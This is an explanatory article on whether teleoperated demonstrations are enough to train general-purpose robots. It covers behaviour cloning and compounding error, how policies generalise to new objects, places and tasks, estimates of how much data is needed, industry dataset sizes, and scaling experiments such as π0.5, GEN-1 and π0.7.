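# Is teleoperation enough to train general-purpose robots? What video, simulation and scenes without people could add

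## How robots learn from demonstrations, and what video lacks

In robot learning, engineers train a robot's controller on data instead of programming its movements by hand. The trained controller, called a policy, is a model that takes in what the robot senses, mostly camera images and its joint positions, and outputs the robot's next actions. The training data often comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and motor commands. One recording of a task from start to finish is called a demonstration.

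Policies trained this way can fold laundry and pack boxes. Researchers disagree about whether the method can also produce a general-purpose robot, one that can handle tasks nobody has shown it. Some argue that teleoperation can never yield enough data, or enough variety, and that robots should learn how the physical world behaves from video, simulation or their own practice. The answer depends on what information a demonstration contains that a video of the same event lacks.

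### One towel fold

*STEAM* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained a two-armed robot to fold a towel. The operator moves a second pair of arms, called leader arms, whose joints match the robot's, and the robot's arms copy the motion. The leader arms in *Hardware-as-Regularization* (2026) are only about 40% of the size of the robot's arms. They pass on their joint angles one to one, so bending a leader arm's elbow by 30 degrees bends the robot's by the same amount.

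The robot folds the towel in five stages. It grasps the corners, lifts and stretches the cloth flat, and then makes three folds. As the operator works through these stages, cameras on both wrists and on the robot's head film at 20 frames a second, and the computer stores the position and orientation of the two grippers with each set of images. Each training example is one instant from this recording. The input is the three images and where the grippers are, and the target is where the operator sent them. The team recorded 240 demonstrations.

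Other laboratories store slightly different numbers. For a carpet-folding task, *XRoboToolkit* (2025) recorded 14 joint readings, 14 position commands and three small images 50 times a second. The demonstrations lasted 20 seconds on average, so 100 such demonstrations yield about 100,000 training examples from about 33 minutes of folding.

Neither list includes how hard the gripper pinched the cloth. Teleoperation can record an indirect sign of the force on an object. For example, the 121 box-flipping demonstrations in *Geometry-aware Policy Imitation* (2025) include motor effort. But Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that operators often can't feel what the gripper touches, which makes it hard to get good recordings of delicate handling.

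### Copying the operator, and drifting off course

The standard way to use such recordings is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to reproduce the recorded action. Call the observation at time t (images and gripper positions) o_t, the recorded action a_t, and the policy π. In its simplest form, training adjusts π to

minimise the average of ‖π(o_t) − a_t‖² over all recorded instants.

Many current policies use a more elaborate version of the formula that allows for several good actions in the same situation, but it still scores the policy on how closely it matches what the operator did, not on whether the towel ends up folded.

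For a narrow task, copying demonstrations can work with very little data. After training on 15 demonstrations of a towel fold, the robot in *MEVION* (2026) succeeded more than five times in a row, even with the towel slightly shifted. The carpet-folding policy in *XRoboToolkit* ran for 30 minutes without a failure and grasped again when a gripper missed. But behaviour cloning on Liu and colleagues' 240 demonstrations succeeded only 33.3% of the time. These folds differ in cloth, hardware and number of steps, so we can't use the results to rank the methods, but they suggest that the number of demonstrations is a poor predictor of reliability.

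When the towel policy failed, it got stuck and did not recover. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that failures like this start with a small error, which puts the gripper somewhere the operator's gripper never was. The next image looks slightly different from anything in the training data, so the next action is a little worse, and the robot moves further into situations it has no examples of. Roboticists call this mismatch between the training data and what the robot encounters in use covariate shift.

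A rough calculation shows how fast errors can build up. Suppose the policy has a small chance ε of making a mistake at each of T steps and never recovers from the first one. That mistake spoils all the remaining steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is about εT²/2. For a fold of 1,000 frames and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each frame, that is about 50 spoiled frames per fold, compared with 0.1 if each mistake spoiled only its own frame. Growth with the square of the task's length is the worst case when the robot picks from a discrete set of actions, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). But robot arms move continuously, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) demonstrates that error can then grow exponentially with task length, even when the physical system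 is stable. Expert recordings that cover enough different situations avoid this exponential growth.

One remedy is action chunking, in which the policy commits to a short burst of movement. The carpet policy predicted 50 frames at a time, and a robot that carries out each burst before looking again makes 20 decisions in a 20-second fold instead of 1,000. Another remedy, described in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), is to alternate between training the policy and gathering examples from the situations it gets into. Liu and colleagues let the towel policy run and had the operator take over when it was about to fail. With 20 of these interventions, 125 of the robot's own attempts and a method for selecting the frames that made progress, success rose to 92.3%. Some of that gain came from the selection method, which helped even on the original demonstrations alone. The number of trials was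 probably small, since 12 successes in 13 tries would give 92.3%.

Compounding error, then, is a serious problem with known treatments, at least for a task that somebody can demonstrate.

### New objects, new places, new tasks

A policy generalises when it works in conditions that its training data did not include. The changes that matter most here are new objects, new places and new tasks. For a robot that has learned to put a carrot on a plate, a new object could be a zucchini, and a new place could be another kitchen with different light and perhaps a higher counter. A new task could be rotating a bottle that the robot has only ever picked up.

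*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts such changes by whether they alter the picture, the instruction or the motion the robot must make. Changing the sink's colour alters only the picture, while changing the carrot's shape also alters the grip. A new verb in the instruction can require a motion the robot has never paired with that object.

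They ran 885 trials on three vision-language-action models, or VLAs, the type of policy at the centre of the dispute. To build a VLA, engineers take a model pretrained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot demonstrations until it outputs actions. OpenVLA, for example, outputs seven numbers at each step: three to move the gripper, three to turn it and one to open or close it. The web training can help a VLA do a task zero-shot, that is, without training examples of that task. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues, 2026) describes an early VLA that moved a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift in this way.

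In that case, the knowledge of who is in the picture transferred, but the robot could already make the motion. In the trials of Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, the models generally handled changes to the picture alone better than changes that required different behaviour, except when the camera angle was new. The team guesses that pretraining on images and text makes a policy robust to changes in appearance but helps much less with new behaviour. That is why new tasks are the hardest of the three, and why the argument over teleoperation is mainly about them.

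### The data pyramid

Yuke Zhu, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin who also leads a research team at Nvidia, arranged the sources of data as a pyramid in *The Data Pyramid for Building Generalist Agents* (2022). Web data forms the wide base. It is enormous and still growing, but unstructured. Synthetic data from simulators sits in the middle. It is unlimited in theory, but people must build the virtual scenes, and the simulated physics differs from the real thing. Real-world data sits at the tip because it is scarce and expensive, though it is easy to learn from. Zhu advised using every layer. He repeated this advice in a June 2026 talk and added that a world model, which predicts what will happen next in a scene, can learn from data in every layer, according to Chen Shuyu's Chinese-language report *UT Austin's Yuke Zhu* (2026).

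Passive video forms the base of the pyramid. It shows what happened but doesn't record motor commands or forces. Egocentric video, filmed with a camera worn by a person at work, comes closest to robot data because software can track the wearer's wrists and fingers in three dimensions and treat their movements as a stand-in for robot actions. Zhu's group does this but still needs some real robot data to transfer the result from human hands to a robot.

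A scheme whose base is human-centred has no separate layer for scenes without people, such as footage of objects falling or water pouring. The argument for using them is that physics is the same whether or not a person is in the picture. *Intercepting the Future* (2026) argues similarly that any video of objects moving in settings relevant to manipulation helps to train a predictor, "regardless of whether a robot appears in the scene". However, its own model was trained on video of people and robots handling objects, so the paper does not test footage that contains neither.

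| Source | Robot actions | Forces | Target robot's own body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Yes | Sometimes, as motor effort | Yes |
| Egocentric video | No, but software can estimate hand motion | No | No, human hands |
| Web video | No | No | No |
| Real scenes without people | No | No | No |
| Simulation | Yes, if a simulated robot acts | Computed, with errors | A model of it |
| Robots' own practice | Yes | Sometimes, as motor effort | Yes |

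Nobody can simply add the missing action labels to video afterwards. McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video*, explain that most of what moves in internet video has no equivalent to a robot's low-level commands. It is also often impossible to tell from unlabelled video which changes a person caused and which would have happened anyway.

### Why a predictor is not yet a policy

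Two formulas make the gap precise. Forward dynamics answers the question of what an action will do:

next image = F(image, action)

Inverse dynamics answers the reverse question, which action leads from one image to a later one:

action = D(image, next image)

Training either of them requires triples of image, action and next image. A teleoperated demonstration is a long sequence of these triples. Passive video contains the images but not the actions.

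A model can still learn from video to predict the next image from the current one alone. *Unified World Models* (2025) treats this as a separate task from forward dynamics. The model predicts what usually comes next, averaged over the actions that might be under way. When a glass slides off a table, nobody is acting on it, so the prediction depends only on physics, which is the appeal of scenes without people. But videos of falling glasses don't show what a particular gripper does to a glass when its motors receive a given command. Video of people folding towels comes closer to what a robot needs because it shows what a fold looks like at each stage, but it still contains no motor commands.

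To act on a prediction, the robot needs D. Let P be the predictor trained on video. Then

action = D(image, P(image))

is a policy: imagine the next image, then work out the command that produces it. *AMPLIFY* (2025) divides the work in this way, so that video without actions can train the predicting half. The other half has to come from recordings that include the robot's commands. They need not be demonstrations of the task in question, or of any task. *Learning to Move Before Learning to Do* (2026) trains inverse dynamics on robot movements with no task attached. So even if the method works perfectly, video reduces and changes the robot data a policy needs without abolishing it. Researchers have variants that use D to label video with estimated actions, or replace the missing label with a learned code for the change between frames (a latent action), or train one model to predict video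 and actions together, as in the world action models that *PhysTrace* (2026) describes.

Some actions also can't be determined from images. A gripper that squeezes a sturdy cup twice as hard as necessary may produce the same pictures as one that squeezes it correctly, and then D cannot distinguish the two commands. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact uncertain. Sometimes the only way to find these out is to push the object slightly.

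### Three claims against relying on teleoperation

People who think teleoperation is not enough tend to run together three complaints that call for different remedies.

The most obvious problem is that there are too few hours of demonstrations. Language models started from a huge stock of existing text; GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, or word fragments. Potter notes that robots have no comparable public stock, that each new recording occupies a robot and a person, and that, as far as he understands, only a fraction of the recordings turn out to be useful. Estimates of the size of the shortage are rough. Enough money would solve it, but it isn't the only problem.

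A second complaint is that the demonstrations vary too little, since the thousandth fold of the same towel adds almost nothing. Teleoperators could in principle fix this by recording more tasks in more homes with more objects. The taxonomy trials by Gao, Belkhale and colleagues give some support to the idea that more varied data helps. When both the picture and the required motion changed, OpenVLA succeeded 22% of the time on average after training on one data set, and 48% after training on a much larger mixture from many robots. But success did not improve significantly on the changes that had given the first version the most trouble, including new camera angles and objects of altered shape.

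The most fundamental criticism of teleoperation is that it teaches motions without teaching how the world responds to them. *IronMan* (2026) attributes this weakness to the web pretraining of VLAs, which uses mostly still images with text and so teaches little directly about change over time. *PDRVLA* (2026) cites an analysis in which several VLAs encoded objects' physical properties only weakly and adapted unreliably when an object's mass changed. The proposed remedy is to start from a model that has learned to predict video, though *DiT4DiT* (2026) calls the superiority of this approach a hypothesis. All three papers propose video-based methods, so none is a neutral source on this weakness.

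The content claim is also easy to overstate, because part of it concerns the training method rather than the data. The next frame of a teleoperated recording shows how the world responded. Plain behaviour cloning ignores that frame, but an engineer could use the same recording to train F. The data itself is limited because operators try to record successes, which leaves few drops, spills and slips to learn from.

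Some roboticists doubt that any of this requires learning from video. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to be trained much like language models, first by large-scale imitation and then by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) in conventional simulators. Robots would then learn much of how the world responds to their actions by practicing in simulation.

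## Estimates of how much data a general-purpose robot needs

Of the complaints about teleoperation, the shortage of hours is the easiest to check with arithmetic. The best-known estimate comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, argues in four steps:

1. One person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that trained today's large vision-language models.
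2. Robots have to learn from video paired with motor commands, and the internet holds no such stock.
3. The largest teleoperated data set he knew of contained about one year of recordings. Many robots and operators, working in parallel, had collected it in under a year.
4. At that rate, a robot data set the size of ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

Goldberg expects general-purpose robots eventually. He uses the 100,000-year figure to argue that companies should first put conventionally engineered robots to work and let them record data on the job, not to forecast how long general-purpose robots will take. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, does this with package-sorting machines, so he has a commercial interest in this approach. He still argued for a 100,000-year gap in a January 2026 interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

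Goldberg credits the conversion from tokens to years to a post by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. He doesn't show the working, but it is easy to reconstruct. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute, or 23,400 tokens an hour. Potter says the biggest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens. Reading 20 trillion tokens at that speed would take 855 million hours, or about 98,000 years of nonstop reading.

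So the total is about right for a current language model. But GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take only about 1,500 years to read, and it could already do many things nobody had specifically trained it to do. If a robot only has to match GPT-3, the target is nearly 70 times smaller than if it has to match a current model.

### A target of 100 million hours

Yao Maoqing, a partner at the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot, gave a lower figure at a forum in July 2026. He thinks the industry may need on the order of 100 million hours of data for robots to have their "ChatGPT moment", as 董 reported in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*. By this he meant a fairly modest standard: a robot that works out of the box, understands open-ended instructions and completes common tasks with a basic success rate of 70 to 80%.

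Goldberg's 100,000 years is 876 million hours, about nine times Yao's target of 100 million. Yao also said that leading language models train on more than 10,000 times as much data as is now available for robots. Applied to Goldberg's total, that ratio implies less than 88,000 hours of robot data. Yao runs a company that sells robot data and co-hosted the forum, so he benefits if robot makers accept his target.

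### What companies have collected

Around 2023, the largest data sets in robot research held a few tens of hours, according to Davison in *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. Then 21 institutions pooled their recordings in Open X-Embodiment and reached about 2,000 hours within months. The roboticist Chris Paxton writes in It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* that Physical Intelligence recorded about 10,000 hours in a year for its first model. That is 1.1 years of continuous recording, about the size of the set Goldberg was thinking of.

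*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) introduces ABC-130K, now the largest open teleoperation set. It covers 195 tasks, with an average of about 670 recordings per task. Scale AI, a data supplier, reports a much larger collection, but some of it comes from robots that operate autonomously.

People collected most of the very large datasets without using robots. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) relies mainly on handheld grippers that record their own movement while a person uses them to do a task. Xiaomi (2026) says these recordings span more than 1,700 scenarios, including homes, shops, factories and outdoor spaces. The half million hours of data used to train Generalist AI's *GEN-1* come largely from wearable devices, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026).

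Egocentric video has grown fastest. Nvidia released a tenth of its collection in November 2026. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) describes the data as video with continuous tracking of head and hands. Maxinsights, a supplier to several robot companies, has the largest collection in the table below, but its figure comes from a promotional article, 新智元's *全球最大，谷歌Figure排队买！这个团队，撑起硅谷最火机器人* (2026).

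| Collection | Hours | How people recorded it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K | 3,500 | Teleoperation | *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* |
| Xiaomi, on robots | 7,200 | Robots in real homes | Xiaomi |
| Physical Intelligence, first model | 10,000 | Robots | It Can Think |
| Scale AI | Over 100,000 | Teleoperation and autonomous robots | Davison |
| Xiaomi, without robots | Over 100,000 | Handheld grippers | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
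| Generalist AI | 500,000 | Largely wearable devices | Generalist AI |
| Nvidia | 1,000,000 | Egocentric video with tracking | O’Shei |
| Maxinsights | 1,500,000 | Egocentric video | 新智元 |

Most of these counts come from the groups that collected the data. An hour of egocentric video is not equivalent to an hour of teleoperation because it contains no robot commands.

Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, may soon surpass all of them, though none of its recordings are teleoperation. It plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film their chores. Its 115,000 weekly users upload about 55 minutes of recordings every second, according to *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026). That rate is plausible, since it works out to roughly five hours per user per week. If it continued, Figure would take in 29 million hours a year and pass Yao's 100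 million in about three and a half years.

### How long a fleet of operators would take

Goldberg's fourth step extrapolates from the output of one data-collection effort. If instead 10,000 operators, each with a robot, each recorded for 2,000 hours a year (eight hours a day for 250 days), they would record a total of 20 million hours a year.

876 million ÷ 20 million ≈ 44 years

100 million ÷ 20 million = 5 years

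A fleet of that size is realistic. AgiBot alone had built 15,000 robots by the end of June 2026, according to a Shanghai official quoted by 董. The operators' assumed output is more doubtful. If half of the recordings are unusable, the time needed doubles to 88 years for Goldberg's figure and 10 years for Yao's. A teleoperated robot also yields only a few hours of data a day, according to 新智元. At four hours a day, with half of the recordings unusable, the fleet would need 175 and 20 years respectively.

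Collection rates also don't stay constant. If the industry records 10,000 hours in the first year and doubles its output every year after that, its total will pass 100 million hours after about 13 years and 876 million after about 16. At that rate, the ninefold disagreement between Yao and Goldberg makes a difference of only about three years. Growth since 2023 has been faster than doubling, but it started from almost nothing, and much of the recent increase came from cheaper methods than teleoperation.

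Reliable prices for an hour of teleoperation are hard to find. One unnamed industry expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk that footage for robot training costs about 100 yuan an hour to capture and 500 to 700 yuan an hour to prepare, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). Preparing 100 million hours at that price would cost 50 to 70 billion yuan. These prices are for video of people, and teleoperation also requires the use of a robot.

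The only cost estimate for robots is Paxton's guess that running 1,000 of them for a year is "likely a billion-dollar project". If each robot records 2,000 hours, that is $500 an hour, or $50 billion for Yao's target. These prices are too uncertain to be conclusive, but they suggest that a teleoperation programme would be limited by cost long before it was limited by time.

### Is reading time the right unit?

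Goldberg's estimate of the data gap equates an hour of reading with an hour of a robot task such as folding towels, and nothing about robot learning supports that equivalence. Assuming a faster reading speed would shrink the gap without any new demonstrations.

Paxton counts tokens instead. He assumes that a robot records ten frames a second and that each frame contributes one useful token, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. His target is 2 trillion tokens, about the size of the training set for Llama 2, a 2023 language model. At 36,000 tokens an hour, one robot would need 56 million hours, or about 6,300 years. Because no robot gathers useful data around the clock, he multiplies by ten and rounds up to 70,000 robot-years.

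The weak point in this estimate is the assumption of one token per frame. Paxton says that a model turns each image into at least hundreds of tokens. If each frame provided 300 useful tokens, a robot would collect as many tokens as Llama 2's training set in about 185,000 hours, and 20 trillion tokens in about 1.9 million hours. Generalist AI's dataset would already be much larger than Llama 2's. The gap between robot data and language data could therefore be enormous or nearly closed, depending on how much of each image is new information to the model. Determining this requires experiments that measure how performance changes as data grows, not just a count of hours.

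Paxton then divides his 70,000 years of data collection among a thousand robots, which would take 70 years with teleoperation alone. He adds ten years of simulated data and ten years of human video for every year of robot data, and divides by ten twice to get 0.7 years. This overstates the time saved, because one year of robot data plus ten of each supplement is 21 years of data, not 100. The robots would need about 3.3 years, which still fits his conclusion that the job could take "just a few years". But this assumes that an hour of simulation or video is as useful as an hour on a robot, which Goldberg doubts in both cases. Paxton also warns that the calculation may fail if the hard part of robotics is the contact between gripper and object.

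Robots may not need as much training data as language models. A VLA learns what a cup is from web pretraining, so its demonstrations don't have to teach that. Much of what a language model learns, such as case law and chess openings, also doesn't help a robot load a dishwasher.

Other factors increase the amount of data needed. A product must be more reliable than a robot that drops one glass in twenty, and robots with different bodies may need their own data. Ambi's machines have recorded 22 years of data, about 190,000 hours, while sorting over 100 million packages, but according to Goldberg they still drop a package a few times an hour. Training only on sorting packages also would not teach a robot to fold towels.

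### Who thinks teleoperation cannot scale

Most critics of teleoperation sell an alternative to it. Skild AI trains robots from human video, and its *Learning by watching human videos* (2026) argues that even a global workforce driving robots around the clock could not reach the trillions of tokens used to train a language model. The post calls this "mathematically unfeasible", but that is wrong if the tokens are measured by how long a person would take to read them. A million operators working ordinary hours would record Goldberg's 876 million hours in about five months. The plan would still be absurdly expensive, because they would need a million robots.

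Nikita Rudin is the chief executive of Flexion, which trains humanoids by trial and error in simulation. Rudin (2026), in *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development*, says that teleoperation data sets are more than 100,000 times smaller than those behind language and vision models, close to Goldberg's ratio. He thinks hiring more operators cannot close the gap because the world keeps producing new variations. Danfei Xu of Georgia Tech, whose group has gathered about 20,000 hours of egocentric data, also considers teleoperation hard to scale. He told the July forum that teleoperation can miss important details of jobs like kneading dough or opening a door with an elbow. But he doesn't think human data can replace robot data.

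Few people seem to claim that teleoperation alone will be enough. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced that "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data" when the company had 270,000 hours of data, but it doesn't depend on teleoperation to collect that data. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gives 2030 as his median date for robots that run a household by themselves. He is optimistic because he expects robots to improve through their own work, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Karl Pertsch, one of the organisers of Open X-Embodiment, comes closest to defending teleoperation. He told Davison that human data "is not a silver bullet" and that fine control will take a large amount of robot data, but he too expects working robots to supply it cheaply.

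*Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader version of this argument, which academic roboticists debated at a conference in May 2025. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Russ Tedrake of MIT said that as his team's demonstrations grew across several tasks, robots began to recover from mistakes without being programmed to. Aude Billard of EPFL, a Swiss university, answered that real-world data is scarce and that tasks vary without limit. Tedrake's observation matters for the estimates because a robot that learns recovery from one task and uses it in another needs fewer demonstrations of each.

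### Counting combinations

Rudin writes that "every variation requires a new demonstration". Taken literally, this allows another estimate that doesn't depend on language models at all.

Suppose a household robot must master 1,000 actions (pour, wipe, fold), 1,000 kinds of object and 100 settings. That makes

1,000 × 1,000 × 100 = 100 million combinations.

Recording a one-minute demonstration of each combination would take 1.7 million hours, or about a month for the fleet of 10,000 operators. But a policy usually needs more than one example. Recording 50 demonstrations of each would take 83 million hours, close to Yao's figure, or about four years for the fleet.

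The total falls sharply if the robot can transfer some of what it learns. If a robot that learns a task in one setting, such as pouring from a jug in a kitchen, can do it in every setting, operators only have to demonstrate the million pairs of action and object. If it could learn each action, object and setting separately and combine them freely, 2,100 sets of demonstrations would be enough.

| What carries over | Cases to demonstrate | Hours, at 50 one-minute demonstrations each |
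|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 million | 83 million |
| Skill carries over between settings | 1 million | 830,000 |
| Actions, objects and settings combine freely | 2,100 | 1,750 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of nearly 50,000, far more than Goldberg's and Yao's estimates do. Including ten different robot bodies would widen the gap, raising the first row to 830 million hours and the last by only about eight hours. The numbers of actions and objects are invented, and many combinations make no sense, such as pouring a chair. Still, the estimate depends much more on how well policies generalise than on the number of things in a kitchen.

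Rudin's premise is too strong. Pertsch describes a robot that picked up a Coke can after co-training on data from other robots that included Coke cans, though its own data had none. Ren Zhiyi of Physical Intelligence told the July forum that some skills learned on cheap arms also transfer to an industrial arm. Both men helped build the systems they describe, and neither example shows how often such transfer fails. The trials by Gao, Belkhale and colleagues suggest that the bottom row is also too optimistic, since their policies handled changes in appearance better than changes in behaviour.

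If that pattern holds, settings are the part of the product that takes the least data to cover, and actions take the most. The calculation also covers only the 1,000 actions on the list, while a general-purpose robot has to manage actions that no operator has demonstrated.

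## Experiments that add more human-collected robot data

Researchers can measure how well policies generalise by training the same kind of policy on more and more data and testing each version on objects, places or tasks it has not seen.

The results often follow a power law, in which multiplying the data by a fixed factor always cuts failures by the same proportion. Suppose the failure rate is proportional to the number of training environments raised to the power −0.3. Training in ten times as many environments then roughly halves failures, because 10^0.3 is about 2. A policy that fails 20% of the time after training in 10 homes would fail about 10% of the time with 100 homes and about 5% with 1,000. If the exponent were −0.5, halving failures would take four times as many homes.

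### One task in 32 places

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured these curves for single tasks. The team recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers, which a person uses without a robot.

The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. To separate the effects of objects and environments, the team recorded 32 objects in one environment, then one object in 32 environments, then 32 environments with a different object in each. They made 120 recordings for each object, environment or object-environment pair. They then trained policies on subsets of the recordings and scored the policies from 0 to 1 on a real robot, with objects or environments that were not in the training data.

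New objects were easier to handle than new environments. Eight training objects were enough for a score above 0.8 on unfamiliar ones, while scores in new environments rose more slowly. In all three experiments, the gap between the score and a perfect 1 shrank roughly as a power law. For the mouse task, 32 pairs of environment and object gave a score of 0.933, and the fitted curve predicts 0.99 at 1,191 pairs. That is 37 times as many pairs for a gap 6.7 times smaller, which implies an exponent of about 0.5. But each curve was fitted to only six points, and the team did not test the prediction.

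Performance followed no clear power law as more demonstrations were recorded in the same place. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs of place and object, it levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. The team therefore advised moving to a new place with a new object after 50 recordings. Four people followed this advice for two further tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, and recorded everything in one afternoon. The resulting policies succeeded 87.5% and 90% of the time in eight new environments.

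An afternoon of data collection was enough partly because the policy started with a vision model pretrained on ordinary images. When the team trained the same vision model from scratch on the water-pouring data, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Each policy also did only one task. The team didn't study how policies handle new tasks because they expected that to require data from thousands of tasks.

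### Three skills from 23 hours

*Contact-Anchored Policies* (Cui, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar recipe to picking up objects and to opening and closing doors and drawers. The team recorded 23.1 hours of demonstrations in 424 environments, using a handheld gripper with an iPhone attached. That comes to about 48 demonstrations per environment, each around four seconds long.

Each skill has its own policy, which receives the point in space where the gripper should touch the object and takes no instructions in words. During training, software finds this point from the moment of contact in each recording. When the robot is in use, a person clicks on the object or a vision-language model chooses the point.

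With a person clicking, the robot succeeded on its first try in 83% of picking trials, 81% of opening trials and 96% of closing trials, all with unfamiliar objects and scenes. Cui and colleagues also sent the picking policy to three outside institutions, which measured success rates of 72% to 88%, although each had a co-author on the paper.

The paper also reports a 56% advantage over large VLAs. The figure is a gap of 56 percentage points on picking alone. The contact policy, with a vision-language model choosing the point, succeeded 81% of the time, against 25% for a version of π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. The comparison shows that a simple skill can work in unfamiliar rooms without thousands of hours of recordings, provided that somebody has chosen the skill in advance. It doesn't show that 23 hours of data are better than a much larger collection, because the two systems also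 differ in their inputs and training methods, and π0.5 has to handle many tasks with one model.

### Teleoperated robots in unfamiliar homes

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used about 400 hours of recordings of people teleoperating two-armed robots on wheels to do chores in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including fixed robot arms in other homes, laboratory robots and labelled web images.

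To test whether variety helps, the team trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version saw the same number of different training samples, so they differed in the number of locations but not in the amount of data. The robots then did four chores in mock homes absent from the training data: putting dishes in a sink, putting items in a drawer, putting away laundry and making a bed.

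Performance generally improved with more training locations. On these chores, the version trained on 104 locations did about as well in unfamiliar test homes as one trained on data from those homes.

A policy trained only on the 400 hours of mobile-robot data from the 104 locations did significantly worse than one trained on the full mix, and so did a policy trained only on data from the test homes. Removing the recordings from other robots also lowered performance. Removing the web images did not significantly affect performance on the chores, but it made the robot worse at picking out unfamiliar kinds of object when someone named them.

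These experiments tested robots in new places and with new objects, but the chores resembled those in the training data. Black and colleagues think it is infeasible to cover every plausible situation in a long job, such as cleaning a kitchen, by collecting more robot data, so they mix in data from other sources.

### Half a million hours from wearable devices

Generalist AI has collected far more hours of data. When it released its GEN-0 model in November 2025, it had 270,000 hours and was adding over 10,000 a week, which it said came from thousands of "data collection devices and robots". In April 2026, the company wrote that the base models of GEN-0 and its successor, GEN-1, had trained only on recordings from wearable devices, with no robot data.

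Such devices save the cost of a robot, but a person still has to do every task. The devices may also capture better movements. According to Generalist AI, teleoperators move more slowly and less fluidly because of delays, poor visibility and a lack of force feedback.

The GEN-0 experiment had two stages. The company pretrained copies of the model on different amounts of the general collection, then trained each copy further on 16 sets of particular tasks. Different people had recorded the data for the two stages in different environments. For each set of tasks, the error in predicting the next action fell with the number of pretraining recordings D as

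L(D) = (D_c / D)^α,

where D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. More general data made every set of tasks easier to learn. But since the model received examples of those tasks in the second stage, the curve does not describe tasks that nobody has demonstrated.

Prediction error is also an unreliable substitute for measuring success on a robot. In the 2024 power-law study, the two often did not match, and Cui and colleagues make the same point. Generalist AI did run blind trials on real robots, and success rose with the amount of pretraining even when the model had only 5.6 hours of data for the task. The best results, up to 99% in some cases, came from combining the full pretraining collection with more than 550 hours of task data.

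GEN-1 was pretrained on half a million hours of data and then needed about one hour of robot data for each new task. Its developer compared it on three tasks with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

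The average rises from 19% in the first column to 64% in the second, which is good evidence that recordings made without a robot can help a robot. The rise to 99% is harder to interpret, because GEN-1 also has better algorithms, practice by reinforcement learning and new forms of human guidance. Dyna Robotics describes a similar pattern. According to 董, its chief scientist told the July 2026 forum that after more than 200,000 hours of pretraining data, one or two extra hours were enough for repetitive jobs such as cutting celery.

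Generalist AI also says that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but the figures it published for GEN-0 only weakly support this. With data from one supplier, pretraining on recordings of people doing whatever they liked gave prediction errors at most about 1% lower than pretraining on recordings of specified tasks. The company's finding about model size is more informative. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while models with 6 or 7 billion continued to improve. If a model stops improving with more data, it may be too small, and the added data could still help a larger model.

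### Tasks nobody demonstrated

Earlier policies did badly when asked for an unfamiliar action. When Nvidia tested its humanoid model GR00T N1 on 12 new verbs, the model succeeded 13.1% of the time and mostly repeated tasks from its training, such as picking things up and placing them.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a policy trained largely on robot demonstrations can do better. The model, a successor to π0.5, learned from demonstrations on many kinds of robot, robots' own attempts, egocentric video and web data. It could press the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker and wipe headphones, although the team had collected no robot data for these tasks. It succeeded 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them, and often more than 90% of the time on familiar combinations of task and robot.

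The robot needed coaching on longer tasks. It failed when simply asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, so a person talked it through steps such as "open the air fryer". The team then used records of this coaching to train a second policy to give the instructions. With that policy, the robot did the job alone about as well as with a human coach, and nobody had to teleoperate it through the task.

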